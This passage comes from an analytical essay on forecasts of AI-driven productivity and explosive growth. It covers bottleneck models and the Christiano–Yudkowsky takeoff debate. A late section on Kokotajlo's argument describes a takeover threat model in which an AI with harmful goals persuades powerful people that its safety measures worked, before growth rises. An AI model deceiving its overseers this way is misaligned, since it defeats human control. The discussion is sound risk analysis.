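In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) put different estimates into the same formula and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times as much. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) allowed for adoption rates and links between industries, and forecast 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year.

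Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI. The researchers weighted the time savings by how much employers pay for such tasks. The paper estimates that if everyone adopted the AI of late 2025 over ten years, labour productivity would grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster. In January 2026 Anthropic lowered this estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points, to allow for tasks that Claude fails at. The estimate falls further if the tasks in a job are complements.

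| Forecast | What it measures | Extra growth a year | Total after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP | 0.07 points | 0.66% |
| Arnon | GDP | 0.2 points at its peak | 1.5% |
| OECD | TFP | 0.25 to 0.6 points | 2.5% to 6.2% |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP | 0.7 points | 7% |
| Anthropic, allowing for failures | Output per hour | 1.0 to 1.2 points | 10% to 13% |
| Anthropic, original | Output per hour | 1.8 points | 20% |

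The rows aren't fully comparable. Output per hour usually rises more than TFP, because firms also add capital. Anthropic sells the product it is assessing, and Claude's estimates don't include the time people spend checking or correcting its work after the conversation ends.

The 2024 forecasts are based on AI as it was in about 2023. Acemoglu's 23% came from research on computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a system that does a single job. A general-purpose model costs far less to set up for one more task, although Soto and colleagues point out that fitting it into a firm's own systems can still be expensive. Acemoglu's estimate of cost savings came from early trials in writing and customer support. AI can now complete much longer tasks on its own, and Soto and colleagues note that the length of the software tasks it can handle has been doubling every several months.

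Acemoglu's estimate multiplies three numbers, so doubling each one raises the total eightfold, from 0.66% to 5.3%, which is within the OECD's range. None of the doubled values would be outlandish for 2026, and Arnon already puts the exposed share at 40%. Acemoglu's method may still be sound, but 0.66% is no longer a sensible upper limit.

The official figures can't yet show which forecast is right. Suppose annual productivity growth typically differs from its average by about one percentage point for reasons unrelated to AI. Even if economists knew exactly what growth would have been without AI, they would need about eight years of data to detect an extra 0.7 points a year at two standard errors, and about a century to detect an extra 0.2 points. Only a large effect, or much better data on individual firms, could settle the question sooner.

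### Bottlenecks or slow adoption?

Bottlenecks and slow adoption would each keep AI's effect on output small by late 2026, so a small effect doesn't favor either explanation. Slow adoption alone would explain it. Three-quarters of American firms still tell the Census Bureau that they don't use AI, and if AI saved 1.4% of all working hours, output would rise by only roughly 1.4% even if nothing else held it back.

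In the trials of software developers, AI increased the number of pull requests by 26%, but people who used AI at work reported saving only 5% to 6% of their hours. Bottlenecks such as meetings and code reviews could explain the difference, but people may also be using AI for only a few of the tasks it could help with. In the four-country survey, executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

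Some evidence suggests that the gains from AI depend on how firms adopt it. Aldasoro and colleagues found that AI raised productivity more in European firms that spent more on training, by 5.9 percentage points for each extra percentage point of spending. This is consistent with firms needing time to learn, and with the J-curve, in which firms spend on reorganisation before they see gains. However, firms that train their staff well may be better in other ways too.

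The Danish results are harder to explain by slow adoption alone, because employment and total pay followed similar trends at employers that encouraged chatbot use and at those that didn't. But the study covers only the first two years and can't show whether the workplaces that encouraged chatbots produced more.

For now, slow and shallow use probably explains more of the small effect than bottlenecks do, because so few firms use AI intensively. Bottlenecks should matter more as use deepens. A good test would follow firms that already use AI heavily. If slow adoption is the main cause, their output should keep rising for years with the same model. But developers release new models every few months, so few firms keep the same one long enough for this test.

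## Must AI do every essential task before growth takes off?

Output can rise while people still do some of the work, and how fast it rises depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. But the largest gains from AI may come only after it can do every task that production needs.

### Gains before the last task

The two ceilings derived earlier for one free task also apply to any larger group of tasks. Suppose all tasks start with equal shares of costs, σ is 0.3, and every automated task becomes free and unlimited. The table shows output relative to its original level.

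| Share of tasks automated | Nobody changes jobs | Freed workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 720 times |
| 99.9% | 19 times | 19,000 times |

Large gains can therefore come well before full automation. Even if nobody changed jobs, automating half of all tasks would raise output by about a third, far more than AI has added so far. But most of the rise comes when few tasks are left to automate. If workers can move freely between jobs, output when people still do 10% of tasks is only about 4% of its level when they do 1%.

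Each time machines take over half of the tasks that people still do, output under free movement multiplies by 2.7. The multiple is the same whether people's share of tasks falls from 100% to 50% or from 2% to 1%, so the growth rate depends on how long each halving takes. Jones and Tonetti's estimates for American business since 1950 imply that a halving takes about 40 years, which would give growth of 2.5% a year. A halving every ten years would give 10%, and explosive growth of 30% a year would require one every 3.8 years. After a decade at that pace, people would still do 16% of the tasks they did at the start.

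By this arithmetic, growth could take off while people were still essential, but the assumptions are generous. They are that automated tasks cost nothing and that about one worker in six moves to a different task every year. If nobody moved, the share of tasks still done by people would have to halve every 14 months to produce 30% growth.

### Why faster automation may raise growth slowly

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) is the starting point for most models of this kind. According to Jones and Tonetti's summary, it assumes that the productivity of people and machines at each task stays constant and that automation proceeds at a given pace. Under these assumptions, bottlenecks can keep growth ordinary even as machines take over more and more tasks. Growth can still explode if AI fully automates both production and research.

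In Jones and Tonetti's model, the pace of automation depends on the economy. Output funds research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. But new ideas get harder to find as old ones accumulate, which slows the loop.

The simulations run the loop at two speeds. They also vary what happens to the last few tasks, because nobody knows whether machines will eventually be able to do everything.

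| | Machines improve as in American business since 1950 | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Income per person compared with the old trend | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| If people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Growth slowly approaches 19% a year | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
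| If 3% of tasks always need people | Growth eventually falls to a low rate | Growth eventually falls to a low rate |

Infinite income is impossible, of course, so the model must stop being realistic some time before then.

In the slower simulation, growth looks the same for 75 years whatever happens to the last few tasks. It rises even if 3% of tasks will always need people, in which case it eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people improve. A long acceleration would therefore not show that machines could do every task.

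In the faster simulation, growth nearly reaches 10% while human labour is still very important. If people's share of tasks approaches zero but never reaches it, labour still receives more than 60% of income in 2040. Growth explodes only when the weak links have almost gone. A simplified equation with the same starting growth and feedback reaches infinity in 23 years, compared with about 40 in the full model.

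The feedback has a simple measure, Φ. In the long run, each 1% rise in total output pays for research that raises output per person by Φ%. If Φ is below 1, the successive rounds get smaller, and growth per person settles at

Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. If Φ is above 1, each round is larger than the last and growth explodes. In the slower simulation, Φ is 0.95 and n is 1%, which gives the 19%.

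With Φ this close to 1, small errors in the automation rate greatly change the simulation's long-run results. By Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, Φ would reach 1 if machines took over 1.75% of the remaining human tasks each year instead of 1.7%. If the true rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, Φ would be about 0.57, and long-run growth would be 1.3% instead of 19%. The simulation is therefore a poor guide to growth in the 22nd century, although slightly faster automation would barely change its results for the next few decades.

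The faster simulation looks too fast in its early years. It shows growth above 5% by 2026, while American output per hour grew by only 2.1% in the year to the third quarter. Machines in general have evidently not been improving as fast as computers, though they could start to, particularly if AI designs them.

### Work that growth can do without

Some tasks may never hold up growth even if only people do them. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or delivering goods, has to expand for output to keep growing; otherwise its price would rise without limit. Supplementary work is valuable, but output can keep growing without more of it. His suggested examples include hospitality, literature and academic economics.

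His model begins with AI that can do any task, including physical ones, for a finite amount of computing power. Once computing power is plentiful enough, AI does some of every kind of bottleneck work. People may continue to do that work too, but they are no longer essential to it. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

A × (Q + H)

where Q is total computing power, H is the computing power that AI would need to replace all the people, and A converts computing power into output. Before AI, more computers were of limited use without more people. In this formula people and computers simply add up, so output eventually grows as fast as computing power.

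AI research makes growth faster still. If computing power grows at rate g, output grows at

g × (1 + 1/β)

where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With g at 20% a year and β at 2, output grows by 30% a year. This is explosive by the usual definition, but the rate stays constant. Restrepo finds no runaway acceleration unless computing power itself runs away.

In this model, AI has to do every kind of bottleneck work, but not every kind of work. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, go further and suggest that automating a limited set of tasks might be enough if output could grow without bound by expanding those tasks alone. Professional sport could stay human, for example, because spectators care about human effort. It is hard to know in advance which tasks belong to the set. Restrepo says this will depend on what people want in the future, and a society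 that insisted on human judges or nurses for everything might turn supplementary work into a bottleneck.

Thompson and colleagues are less confident that computing power will keep growing. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. Graphics chips, which AI mostly uses, kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can make up for slower improvement in chips, but otherwise more computing power requires proportionally more spending.

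Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) makes that spending part of the model. Investors decide how much to spend on computing power, computing power and better software determine the share of tasks AI can do, and the extra output pays for more investment. The economist Ben Golub points out in a review that labour becomes something investors can accumulate, much like Coey's digital workers.

In the model's default scenario, world output grows by 23% in 2027, according to *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast by sceptical economists. The IMF expects 3.4%. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the model's optimal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a fifth of world GDP and far more than anyone spent. Investors may have doubted the payoff or been unable to buy the chips at a sensible price, and the model captures neither problem well enough. That explanation is simpler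 than supposing that they should have spent that much and failed to see it.

Epoch AI accepts that GATE leaves out some bottlenecks, but worries that adding more to make its forecasts less extreme would prejudge the result. That worry is fair, though leaving them out also prejudges the result. The model's account of how automation speeds up growth is more convincing than its predicted dates. Trammell and Korinek review several families of growth models and find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, robustly leads to much faster growth, even without automated research.

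### When AI does the research

Some researchers expect AI to remove bottlenecks by automating its own development. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. If doubling the number of researchers more than doubles efficiency, each round of improvement is larger than the last. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. It concludes that fully automated AI research could produce dramatically better AI within months, even without more computing power.

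Better AI software would not by itself raise output much, for the same reason that unlimited software would add only about 2% to GDP. To raise output a lot, AI has to take over other work. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes an argument that this would happen quickly, because automated engineers would solve "all the remaining bottlenecks to fully automating everything".

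*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea with a model in which research in one sector helps research in others. For example, better chips speed up software research, and better software speeds up chip design. Higher output also pays for more research of every kind. Growth explodes if these two feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere leads to unlimited growth within six years.

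The six years start when the automation happens, so they don't indicate when AI will be able to do the research. The 5% also matters because it means software research has some help from automation in the rest of the economy, whereas the quoted passage expects automated AI research to be enough. Trammell and Korinek likewise find that automating research would speed up a transformation but may not cause one without automated production.

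If every sector automates equally, automating only 13% of tasks is enough to reach the threshold for explosive growth, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of the same research. Chip research matters most, because the difficulty of finding new ideas has risen much more slowly there than in other fields.

According to the summary, the 13% threshold depends on labour's share of income, how quickly ideas get harder to find, and how many tasks are automated, but the summary doesn't mention σ. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses automated 13% of the remaining human tasks about every eight years after 1950, yet growth didn't explode. One likely reason is that automated tasks became a smaller share of costs as they got cheaper, which a threshold without σ would not capture. Research may also have been automated more slowly than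 production.

Davidson and colleagues consider bottlenecks separately and find that they don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. The halving arithmetic shows how. Suppose machines take over half of all human tasks in ten years, half of the rest in the next five, and half of what is left in the next two and a half. With σ at 0.3, free automated tasks and free movement, growth would be as follows.

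| Years | Share of the original tasks that people still do at the end | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 50% | 10% |
| 10 to 15 | 25% | 22% |
| 15 to 17.5 | 12.5% | 49% |

These figures are illustrative and are not a result from the paper. Every remaining task is still essential, and tasks are just as hard to substitute as before. But growth passes 30% a year while people still do more than an eighth of their original tasks, because the bottlenecks disappear faster and faster. Much of the disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is therefore about pace, which they estimate from how machines improved in the past, while Davidson and colleagues use recent progress in AI.

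### Bottlenecks in research

Research has slow steps too. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives the example of developing a cancer drug. (The Jones in Jones and Tonetti is Charles Jones.) AI can help predict the structure of a protein, but researchers still have to find a compound that disrupts the disease and test it in cells, animals and people.

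He treats research as a set of complementary tasks, with a fixed budget to divide between people and machines. For small improvements, the percentage increase in the pace of progress equals the percentage improvement in machines multiplied by their share of research spending. If machines account for 20% of spending, making them 10% better speeds up progress by about 2%. As with Hulten's theorem, this rule overstates the effect of large improvements.

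The same model still allows for much faster research. A laboratory can spend what it saves on the tasks that still need people, so the maximum speedup is the same as when workers can move freely. At σ = 0.3, research would progress 2.7 times as fast as with people alone if free and unlimited AI did half of all research tasks, and 27 times as fast if it did 90%.

Those figures rest on the assumption that money can buy more of the slow tasks. A single laboratory can hire more technicians at the going wage, but if every laboratory tried, wages would rise and few would get many more. Money also cannot shorten the wait in a long clinical trial. Benjamin Jones also warns of "double bottlenecks", where slow steps in research limit new ideas and slow steps in production limit what those ideas add to output. Automated research should therefore have its fastest effects in fields where most experiments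 are quick, such as software and mathematics, and slower effects in medicine.

Firms' incentives may also matter. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) presents a model in which automating more research tasks first encourages firms to try more radical combinations of ideas. Under some conditions, further automation has the opposite effect, because rivals overtake each invention too quickly for a radical one to pay off. Total progress can still speed up if small inventions come often enough.

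Data could be another slow input. In *Data-Driven Automation*, where production generates the data that machines learn from, the share of tasks that people do eventually falls as a power of time if firms make no new investment. The share might, for example, halve in ten years, then take 20 years to halve again, and then 40. This slowing is the reverse of the accelerating pattern in the table, and people keep doing some tasks for a long time because they are still cheaper than machines.

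Yet growth in this model explodes once firms can accumulate capital, even if tasks are strongly complementary and extra data adds less and less. More capital generates more data, which improves the machines already in use and lets them do new tasks. Having many jobs that still need people therefore protects less against explosive growth than it seems to. The model is theoretical and doesn't estimate how many years the explosion would take.

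### Cognitive and physical work

An AI that can do everything a remote worker does might still be unable to fit a pipe. Restrepo's results require AI that can do physical as well as cognitive work, and he assumes that computers can control whatever machines the physical work requires. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, drops that assumption. In his main numerical example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as an hour of cognitive work. If computing power grows by 22% a year, AI can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years, but all the physical work only after 92 years.

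These dates are mainly illustrative. The economy in the example has the equivalent of only 500,000 full-time workers, and a larger workforce would take longer to replace. If computing power grew faster, doubling every year, the 92 years would shrink to 27.

How much cognitive AI could do without robots depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, between cognitive and physical work. Bara sets it at 1. If each kind of work accounts for half of output, computing power that grows by 20% a year then adds ten percentage points to annual growth indefinitely, even if people do all the physical work. This would mean, for example, that producing ever more designs for each building kept adding value, which seems doubtful.

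With σ at 0.3, even unlimited cognitive work raises output by only a limited amount. If cognitive work initially makes up a third of costs, output rises by 19% if nobody changes jobs and 78% if everyone can. Spread over ten years, that would add between 1.8% and 5.9% a year. AI with general cognitive capability could thus bring a decade of clearly faster growth before robots could do physical work, but it could not sustain explosive growth unless it also improved physical work.

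AI that could do all cognitive work would probably speed up physical automation too, since designing robots and their control software is largely cognitive work. But engineers would still have to build prototypes, see how they fail and set up factories. Even robots that could do any physical job would have little effect on world output until there were a great many of them. If the world began with a million and the number doubled every year, it would take ten years to reach a billion. Growth would be rising throughout that time, so it might climb steeply, rather than pause, between the arrival of AI that can do all cognitive work and AI that can do all physical work as well.

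### If AI could replace all labour

Bottleneck arguments can seem inconsistent with the meaning of general capability. *Taking AGI Literally*, an April 2026 draft by the economist Tom Cunningham, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. By that definition, AI that still needs a person for some essential task is not yet AGI. Cunningham reads the work of Jones and Tonetti, Gans and Goldfarb, and Benjamin Jones as predicting modest growth because AGI is decades away, and asks why they would be confident in that timeline.

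He imagines 100 million AI workers in 2030, each equivalent to one person, and assumes their number doubles every year. If labour receives two-thirds of income and σ between labour and capital is 1, he expects GDP to grow by a third in a year, and soon to double annually as capital catches up. The estimate of a third looks too low, because doubling the labour force in such a model raises GDP by 59% (2^(2/3) ≈ 1.59).

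Slow adoption would not hold back growth for long. Cunningham supposes that actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap to potential output each year, a rate at which closing half the gap takes about 20 years. If potential output doubles every year, it reaches 32 times its starting level after five years. By then actual output has nearly tripled, and within a few more years it is almost doubling annually too. He argues similarly that the more a regulation costs, the greater the pressure to evade or repeal it.

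His definitional point is correct, but it is about what happens after AI reaches general capability, so it can't show that growth has to wait until then, or how close general capability is. He also cites a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute that included a rapid-progress scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Experts expected this scenario to add only 1.5% to growth (presumably per year) between 2025 and 2050, compared with slow progress. He finds the forecast hard to understand. Part of the explanation could be that "most" tasks is not all tasks, and the remaining ones might still hold output back, but the experts would then need to believe that these gaps will last another 20 years.

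Full automation also leaves bottlenecks other than labour. Cunningham accepts that land, energy and minerals must eventually limit growth. Energy could limit it quite early. His 100 million AI workers would become 3.2 billion by 2035. If each used one kilowatt, they would need about as much electricity as the world uses today. More efficient chips would reduce the need, and AI workers could help to build power stations, but building a power station takes longer than starting another copy of an AI.

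Land and minerals are harder to increase, and reassigning workers doesn't create more of either. Suppose they account for 5% of costs and everything else becomes free and unlimited. With σ at 0.3, output could rise only 3.6-fold. Growing at 30% a year, it would reach that limit in about five years, so growth could be explosive and then stop. With σ at 0.7, the limit would be more than a thousandfold. The limits also rise if AI finds ways to grow more food per hectare or replace a scarce metal with a common one, and a shortage would make that research very profitable.

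## Does steady GDP growth show that powerful AI is far off?

World GDP is growing by about 3% a year, much as it did before generative AI existed. Some people infer that AI able to transform the economy must be far off, because weaker versions would come first and would already have raised growth. This inference works only if growth rises well before powerful AI arrives. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on AI safety, argued in 2021 about whether it would.

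### Gradual growth or a sudden break?

Christiano predicted in 2018 that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, which he called a "slow takeoff". According to AI Impacts, a research group, his definition also requires output to double over eight years before it first doubles in two. Doubling in four years takes average growth of 19% a year, and doubling in eight takes 9%. At the 3.1% growth that the IMF expects for 2026, doubling would take 23 years.

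Christiano's reason is that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one. Before anyone builds AI that can make output grow by 100% a year, someone should have built AI that can make it grow by 50%, probably years earlier. He accepts that nuclear weapons were an exception, since no earlier bomb was nearly as powerful. But companies are trying to make AI useful, so he expects its usefulness to rise fairly smoothly.

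Yudkowsky replied that he expected world GDP to stay on trend until AI suddenly ended the world, partly because of regulation. He argued that people can already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one in an hour gains almost nothing when approval to sell it takes years. He thinks the same is true of houses, aircraft and medical devices. In his example, the company that ends the world could have used the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but the world ends a few years before regulators would have approved it. Adoption is also slow where the law allows it.

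If he is right about regulation, AI could become extremely capable without making people much richer. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* suggests a separate term for that situation, because "slow takeoff" implies fast economic growth.

His other main reason is that general intelligence may have a threshold. He compares it to a nuclear reactor. If each neutron releases 0.999 new ones on average, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations, but at 1.001 they grow to 22 billion. Similarly, chimpanzees have brains much like ours but less than a tenth of our effect on the world. A small change in design might therefore turn an AI with modest economic value into one that can do almost anything.

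On regulation, Christiano answered that AI could still improve factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into data centres. Some countries might forbid the necessary building, but he thought it unlikely that all of them would. Yudkowsky pointed out that rich countries tend to make the same regulatory mistakes, such as restricting immigration. But if even one country that produced a tenth of world output avoided those mistakes and grew by 30% a year, it would add about three percentage points to world growth, roughly doubling it.

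Christiano replied to the point about a threshold that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will build general abilities into AI as soon as those abilities help. He also expects that when AI overtakes human researchers, it will be improving about as fast as they can improve it. The time AI needs to double its effect on research might then fall from 12 months to six and then to three, rather than from a year to a few seconds.

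Yudkowsky responded that important inventions often come from odd prototypes outside the main area of investment, as the Wright brothers' aircraft did. He sees no reason why the first AI to cross the threshold must resemble products that already earn trillions of dollars.

### Does removing the last person remove a limit?

Christiano also argued that full automation needn't cause a jump in output. By the time machines can run a process without people, people will be adding only modestly to what it produces. For example, an editor who makes AI-written manuals 5% better isn't a bottleneck, so publishing them without the editor changes little.

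This is harder to reconcile with bottlenecks. If the law requires an inspector to sign every shipment, and the inspector can sign 50 a day, a factory that could fill 5,000 orders a day will ship only 50. Removing the requirement would raise output a hundredfold. Christiano is probably right about work where people improve the quality and wrong about work that can't be done without them, and most industries have both kinds.

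Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a bet that would settle their disagreement, without much success. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth would look like Christiano's prediction coming true, but said his own view didn't rule it out. He also couldn't win the bet until the world had ended. He expects steady growth whether powerful AI is two years away or 20, so in his view steady growth is almost no evidence of when it will arrive.

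### How a fast-growing sector stays hidden

Even if Christiano is right, GDP growth may give little warning of powerful AI. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI starts as a tiny part of the economy, so it can grow very quickly for years without much effect on total output.

Suppose AI produces $10 billion of output in a $100 trillion world economy. Suppose also that AI output triples every year, all other output grows by 3% a year, and total output is the sum of the two, as it would be if AI were a perfect substitute for people.

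| Year | AI output | AI's share of world output | World growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 billion | 0.03% | 3.0% |
| 3 | $270 billion | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| 5 | $2.4 trillion | 2% | 4.4% |
| 6 | $7.3 trillion | 6% | 7.0% |
| 7 | $22 trillion | 15% | 14% |
| 8 | $66 trillion | 34% | 33% |
| 9 | $197 trillion | 60% | 70% |
| 10 | $590 trillion | 81% | 121% |

After five years, AI output has grown 243-fold, while world output growth has risen by less than 1.5 percentage points. The first one-year doubling of world output begins about eight and a half years in. Output more than doubles over the four years before that, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. But growth stays below 5% until roughly three years before the one-year doubling.

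Christiano makes nearly the same calculation in his reply to the post, and concludes that the four-year doubling comes first only if AI output grows less than about threefold a year. With 3% growth elsewhere, the threshold is about 3.2-fold. He has raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, although he expects most of those cases to fall close to the boundary. He puts the chance of the kind of sudden leap that Yudkowsky's side describes at less than 10%.

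In another reader's scenario, AI is initially worth $9 billion and doubles every year, and world GDP doubles during 2033. Annual doubling of AI isn't quite enough to produce that result, because a total can't grow faster than its fastest-growing part. World growth would approach 100% a year without reaching it.

The real economy differs from this example in ways that could make the warning longer or shorter. AI currently makes people more productive as well as producing things by itself, so it can raise total output before it can replace anyone. Building chips and running experiments also takes time, however many AI researchers there are. Christiano thinks both factors would slow the takeoff. But the warning could be shorter because most AI systems might work on AI research, where relatively few people work today. AI equivalent to a few million researchers could then speed up AI progress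 noticeably while still being tiny next to a workforce of billions.

Today's figures can go into the same calculation. Korinek and McKelvey reported an estimate of about $250 billion for American "AI GDP" in 2025, a year in which spending on computing for AI rose 2.4-fold. If AI output also grew 2.4-fold every year and was added to a $120 trillion world economy, world growth would be 3.7% in 2027, 6.7% in 2029 and 21% in 2031. Near-normal growth in 2027 could therefore be followed by explosive growth soon after 2030. This isn't a forecast, since spending probably can't grow that fast for six years and today's AI can't replace most workers.

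### Why computers haven't already raised growth

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the host asks why growth has been flat or falling for 50 years if computers have been getting closer to general AI. Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, answers that computers have so far done only a small part of the economy's work. Doubling the number of computers mostly provides more of what they already do well, whereas doubling a country's population can double its output once buildings and machines catch up, because the new people can do every kind of work.

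He estimates that each doubling of computing power has raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling, or 15%. At that rate, a billionfold increase in computing power raises revenue only 64-fold. As computers become able to do more tasks, he expects the effect to grow until each doubling of computing power at least doubles revenue.

Shulman also estimates that an H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, does about as much computation as a human brain. Ten million of them would add only about 0.1% to the computation already done by eight billion people. Earlier computers were closer to ant brains, so he isn't surprised that doubling their number didn't double the economy.

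The comparison with brains is rough, because a chip's usefulness depends on its software. His main point still rests on the same reasoning as Jones and Tonetti's bottlenecks, though he expects machines to take over the missing tasks much sooner. Conversable Economist expects AI to keep improving very rapidly but its effect on growth to be modest for a decade or two. These writers disagree about future growth, but none of them would treat slow growth today as a sign that AI isn't improving.

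### Could the danger come before the growth?

Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that a government that waits for growth to pick up before dealing with AI's risks could act too late. By then, the world may have passed the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. AI's abilities would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two may require different abilities and take different amounts of time to follow from them.

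An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction might pay for its advice. Raising world output also takes longer, because it means designing products, testing them and building factories, whereas an AI with harmful goals might only have to convince a few powerful people that its safety measures had worked. Kokotajlo doubts that AI would speed up economic growth before it could make a takeover possible. He supposes that growth speeds up once AI has automated 30% of human tasks, and thinks those tasks could easily include enough for a takeover.

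Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and controlled the world's oceans, but world economic growth didn't really pick up until about 1850. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objected that growth was already high by historical standards in 1700. Kokotajlo replied that he chose 1700 because growth first began to look unusual then, and that the point of no return had already passed.

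The example shows that power can shift before output does, but not how often this happens. Kokotajlo himself says that with AI, growth could rise years before any point of no return. His argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on GDP as a warning, but only weak evidence that a takeover will come before growth rises.

Jones reaches a similar conclusion by considering bottlenecks. In a June 2026 interview published by McDowell (2026), he says that his simulations first made him optimistic, because growth rose so slowly that people would have decades to adapt. He then realised that the harms could come before the benefits, because breaking one link is enough to make a whole chain useless. He now worries more than he did a year earlier, partly because Anthropic's Mythos model already seems able to hack computers as well as the best people can.

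Some harms also have bottlenecks. Jones's other example is a terrorist who asks AI to design a deadly virus, but as he acknowledges, making the virus may require a laboratory. Hacking requires little beyond a computer, so it is probably the kind of harm that AI can speed up most.

Jones also estimates how much is worth spending to reduce such risks. If people value avoiding a 1% chance of death at $100,000 each, more than a year of American GDP per person, spreading that sum over 20 years comes to about 5% of GDP a year. He warns that the calculation ignores whether the spending would work, but thinks at least $100 billion, a third of 1% of American GDP, is easy to justify.

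### How do these views look in late 2026?

In the 2021 exchange, Christiano said that before AI transformed the world, he expected to see hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on AI research, a huge expansion of chip manufacturing, rising prices for its inputs, and soaring valuations for AI companies. Yudkowsky said this sounded nearly impossible on his model. By 2026, the biggest data-centre companies were spending about $800 billion a year and had pushed up the price of memory chips. Much of that money goes on serving customers rather than on research, and Christiano also expected AI revenue in the trillions, which hasn't happened. Still, investment looks more like what Christiano expected than what Yudkowsky did.

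AI coding tools have grown even faster than Christiano expected. He suggested that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, might start below $10 million a year and double annually, which would bring it to less than $320 million after five years. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts revenue from one later product, Anthropic's Claude Code, at more than $2.5 billion a year. Yudkowsky had said that neither stagnation nor a massive leap would surprise him, so this result doesn't count against him.

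Gains in AI haven't visibly sped up GDP growth. Yudkowsky expected this, but it is also consistent with Christiano's view if the first year in which world output doubles is at least four or five years away.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group to which Kokotajlo belongs, thinks powerful AI is much closer than that. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI down. This means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

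Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, the group calculates that AI alone is speeding up progress about 1.7-fold, five months ahead of its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*.

The group's forecasts have moved a lot in a year. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that at the end of 2025 the group expected superintelligence in 2034, later than the scenario had suggested. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they could check were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they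 later revised to 75%. Forecasts that move by years within months are a reason to take the possibility of powerful AI arriving soon seriously, but not to treat 2027 as settled.

If the forecast is right, Christiano's order could hold only if the economy takes some time to respond. Growth in 2025 and 2026 was ordinary, so for world output to double between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028, it would have to grow by about 37% in both 2027 and 2028. A four-year doubling that began in 2027 would need growth of 19% a year and would end in 2030.

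Steady growth is still some evidence about timing. As an illustration with made-up probabilities, suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to transform the economy in three years or in 20. If the transformation is three years away, the chance that growth would still look normal today might be only 20% on Christiano's view and 95% on Yudkowsky's. If it is 20 years away, growth should look normal on both views. Someone who finds the two views equally plausible should then lower the chance of three years from 50% to about 37%. If the choice were between six years and 20, normal growth would hardly change the odds, because it would be expected on both views.

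### What would give an earlier warning?

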